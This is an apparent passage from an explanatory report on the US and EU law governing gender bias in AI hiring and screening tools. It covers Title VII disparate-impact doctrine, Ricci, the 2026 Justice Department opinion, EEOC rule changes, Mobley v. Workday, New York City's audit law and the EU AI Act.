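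Both kinds of edit require access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can edit models whose developers publish the weights, such as Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Employers that use Claude, GPT or Gemini over the internet can't edit them, and neither could Karvonen and Marks, who could only measure the gaps in those models. These employers can hide names, change the prompt and test the results, or ask the developer to make the edit. They could also switch to an open model, but would then have to maintain the edit themselves and retest it whenever they change the model or the task.

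## What US and EU law allows

Some fixes that work technically are illegal. US and EU law both let employers hide gender from the people and programs that choose between applicants, but restrict employers' use of gender in making that choice. Much of the legal uncertainty concerns methods such as reweighting, which use gender to build a model that may then make decisions without it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

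Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without a sufficient business reason, regardless of the employer's intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and an intelligence test unrelated to the work. Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

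A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

A tool like Amazon's, whose results were close to random, should fail at the second step. Research on fixes matters at the third step. For example, deleting gendered words from the online biographies narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, so an applicant could present deletion as the better practice.

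Both prohibitions protect men too, so an employer whose language model favours women in callbacks also takes a legal risk. If a name alone changes the decision, the applicant might claim disparate treatment, but courts have not settled whether a model's response to a name counts as intent by the employer.

### Adjusted scores and the New Haven exam

In 1991 Congress also banned employers from using sex or race to adjust scores on "employment related tests", set different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results. Congress was targeting a 1980s practice in which state employment offices reported aptitude scores as percentiles within an applicant's own racial group.

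The model of the hypothetical hiring committee scored suitable men at 0.8 and suitable women at 0.4. A cut-off of 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women would undo the committee's prejudice, but US law bans separate cut-offs by sex on an "employment related test". Courts have not decided whether a score computed from a résumé is such a test. The answer may matter little, because separate cut-offs are disparate treatment anyway. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the FBI to require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, reasoning that physical differences made the two standards equally demanding, but separate cut-offs for résumé scores have no comparable justification.

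*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from an exam that New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters for promotion to lieutenant. Of the 43 White candidates, 58% passed, compared with 32% of the 19 Black candidates, a ratio of 0.54 under the four-fifths rule. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were White. After seeing the results, the city discarded them because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Eighteen firefighters, 17 of them White, then sued.

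The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take such action only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The low ratio was not enough, because the exam was job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

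This distinction suggests that it matters when a model is chosen. A developer who compares two models on old records and picks the one with the smaller gender gap is designing a test, while an employer who runs a model on this year's applicants, sees that it selected only men and switches models is doing something much closer to what New Haven did.

### Which fixes an employer can use

This is how the main fixes stand under Title VII. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the statute and earlier cases.

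| Fix | Position |
|---|---|
| Hiding gender from recruiters or the model | Lawful |
| Recording gender to check the results | Lawful |
| Setting gender to its midpoint inside the model, for everyone | Probably lawful |
| Reweighting, if gender is not an input | Undecided |
| Separate cut-offs, or extra points for women | Unlawful for tests, and probably for other scores |
| Ranking quotas | Probably unlawful outside a valid affirmative action plan |

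Hiding gender from a model doesn't protect an employer from a disparate-impact claim if proxies still produce a gap. If a reweighted model uses gender as an input, it would give a woman and a man with the same résumé different scores, which is hard to distinguish from adding points. Without that input, the finished model applies one rule to everybody, and *Ricci*'s remark about design supports this approach. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, however, considers even a neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By the same logic, reweighting to raise women's selection rate would be illegal.

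The best precedent for ranking quotas is *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although Johnson scored 75 in an interview and Joyce 73. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion because gender was one factor among several in a flexible, temporary plan. A rule like LinkedIn's, which sets a minimum number of women among the top k candidates for every k, is much more rigid, though it affects whom recruiters see, not directly whom they hire.

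### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. An April 2025 executive order directed it and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional.

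The argument begins with the Constitution, which guarantees equal treatment by the government but not equal outcomes. An employer that can be liable for a disparity alone has a reason to hire by race to avoid lawsuits, as New Haven's decision illustrates. The government may not discriminate by race itself, so it may not pressure employers into doing so. To save Title VII from this objection, the Office reads disparate impact as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and narrows each step of a case:

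- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must already allege facts that make this plausible when filing the suit.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and similar selection procedures count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- The applicant's alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

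On this reading, most screening software would pass the second step, since a score learned from past hires has a plausible connection to the job. The third step would exclude many technical fixes. For example, preferential sampling closed most of the gender gap in Kamiran and Calders' census experiment but slightly lowered accuracy, so an employer could reject it as less effective. The accuracy score might only measure agreement with prejudiced labels, but an applicant would have to prove that.

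The Office's reasoning is weaker for gender than for race. Its constitutional argument is almost entirely about racial classifications, which courts allow only for compelling reasons. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding test when the government classifies people by sex, but the Office applies its conclusions to all of Title VII.

Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that this wording covers effects. They also object that the Office relied heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, while the majority reconciled the two prohibitions without striking either down, and that the Office offered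 no evidence that disparate-impact law makes employers hire by race. These are strong objections to the claim that the established reading is unconstitutional, though *Ricci* expressly left the constitutional question open. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows adds that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing means of holding employers accountable for automated screening.

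The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and courts can ignore it. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can still enforce their own laws.

The EEOC acted on it quickly, rescinding its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action at the end of June. Employers can no longer defend a preference for women by showing that they relied on them in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). *Johnson* remains good law unless the Supreme Court overrules it. In October the EEOC also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

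On 8 December the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' sex and race each year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have used such data to favour some groups, and that investigators can still subpoena it. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination", according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not have shown a screening tool's selection rates. A separate EEOC plan to end the duty to keep records for analysing selection procedures by sex and race could do more damage to audits of hiring software.

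### The future of the four-fifths ratio

The four-fifths ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for enforcement and has never been part of Title VII. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test produces a disparity must validate the test with a study that meets between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The Office of Legal Counsel attacked this requirement but did not discuss the ratio itself.

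National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has since sent the White House, for review, a rescission of decades-old hiring guidelines, almost certainly these. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its rules. The EEOC's plan does not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines, and the Labor Department has its own copy.

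Rescission would deprive employers of an accepted way to defend their tests, but they could still be held liable. Courts can still use the ratio, but they also look at statistical significance, which is often more informative. Suppose an employer selects three of five men and two of five women. The ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the gap. Another employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. Its ratio of 0.9 looks safe, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

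### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers screen applicants with software they buy, so applicants need to know whether they can sue the supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

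In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software to reject applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those of disparate impact. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

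The group claim that Lin approved in 2025 concerns age, not gender. But her reasoning about agents also applies to Title VII, so it would help a woman who sued a supplier over gender. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so the opinion is of little help to Workday against the age claim.

### New York City's audits and the state laws

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

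The auditor calculates a four-fifths ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Auditors must also report ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal a disadvantage for Black men that separate figures for sex and race would hide. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

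If a tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The audits provide little information about hiring tools in general, because few employers publish them. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers can decide for themselves that theirs doesn't qualify. Employers with poor results have a reason to do so. Enforcement has been weak. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state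 comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

State laws differ on whether discrimination by AI must be intentional to be illegal. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Under California's rules, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

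### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people, including software that targets job adverts, as high-risk. The software's makers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also document the system, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy. Employers must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform applicants that they are using it. For a large company, fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

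These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. Existing law against sex discrimination applies in the meantime. Meta, for example, lost a case under it before the Dutch equality body.

The EU AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories, defined in EU data protection law, include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not gender. Auditors therefore need only an ordinary legal basis to compare women with men, but they also need the Act's permission to compare Black women with White women.

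The Act sets no maximum gender gap. It permits the use of data to correct bias, but that does not make every correction lawful. Older judgments of the EU's Court of Justice set the limits on preferring women.

### Automatic preference and the tie-break

In 1995 the European Court of Justice decided the case of Eckhard Kalanke, who had applied for a management job in Bremen's parks department. A woman, Heike Glissmann, was equally qualified, and a local law gave her priority because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court held that EU law does not allow such absolute and unconditional priority.

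Two years later it upheld a similar rule in the case of Hellmut Marschall, a German teacher who wanted a promotion. That rule also preferred an equally qualified woman, but made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted this rule on condition that every male candidate gets an objective assessment of his individual circumstances. It noted that equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances, because employers may assume that women will interrupt their careers. In 2000, in a Swedish case about a professorship, it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates.

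Extra points that lift less qualified women over more qualified men would therefore be illegal. Software could apply a tie-break, but an automatic one would resemble Bremen's rule, because nobody would consider the individual man. It is also unclear when two scores should count as tied. A candidate with 80.1 is hardly better than one with 80.0, and if the labels were biased against women, the true order may be the reverse.

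EU law gives employers more freedom at the interview stage. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a German state to reserve at least half the interview places for women in fields where they were underrepresented, provided the women met all the requirements of the job. An employer could rely on that judgment to defend a LinkedIn-style rule for shortlists if everyone on the list is qualified and a person makes the final choice on merit. The Court has not ruled on such software or on models trained with reweighted data.
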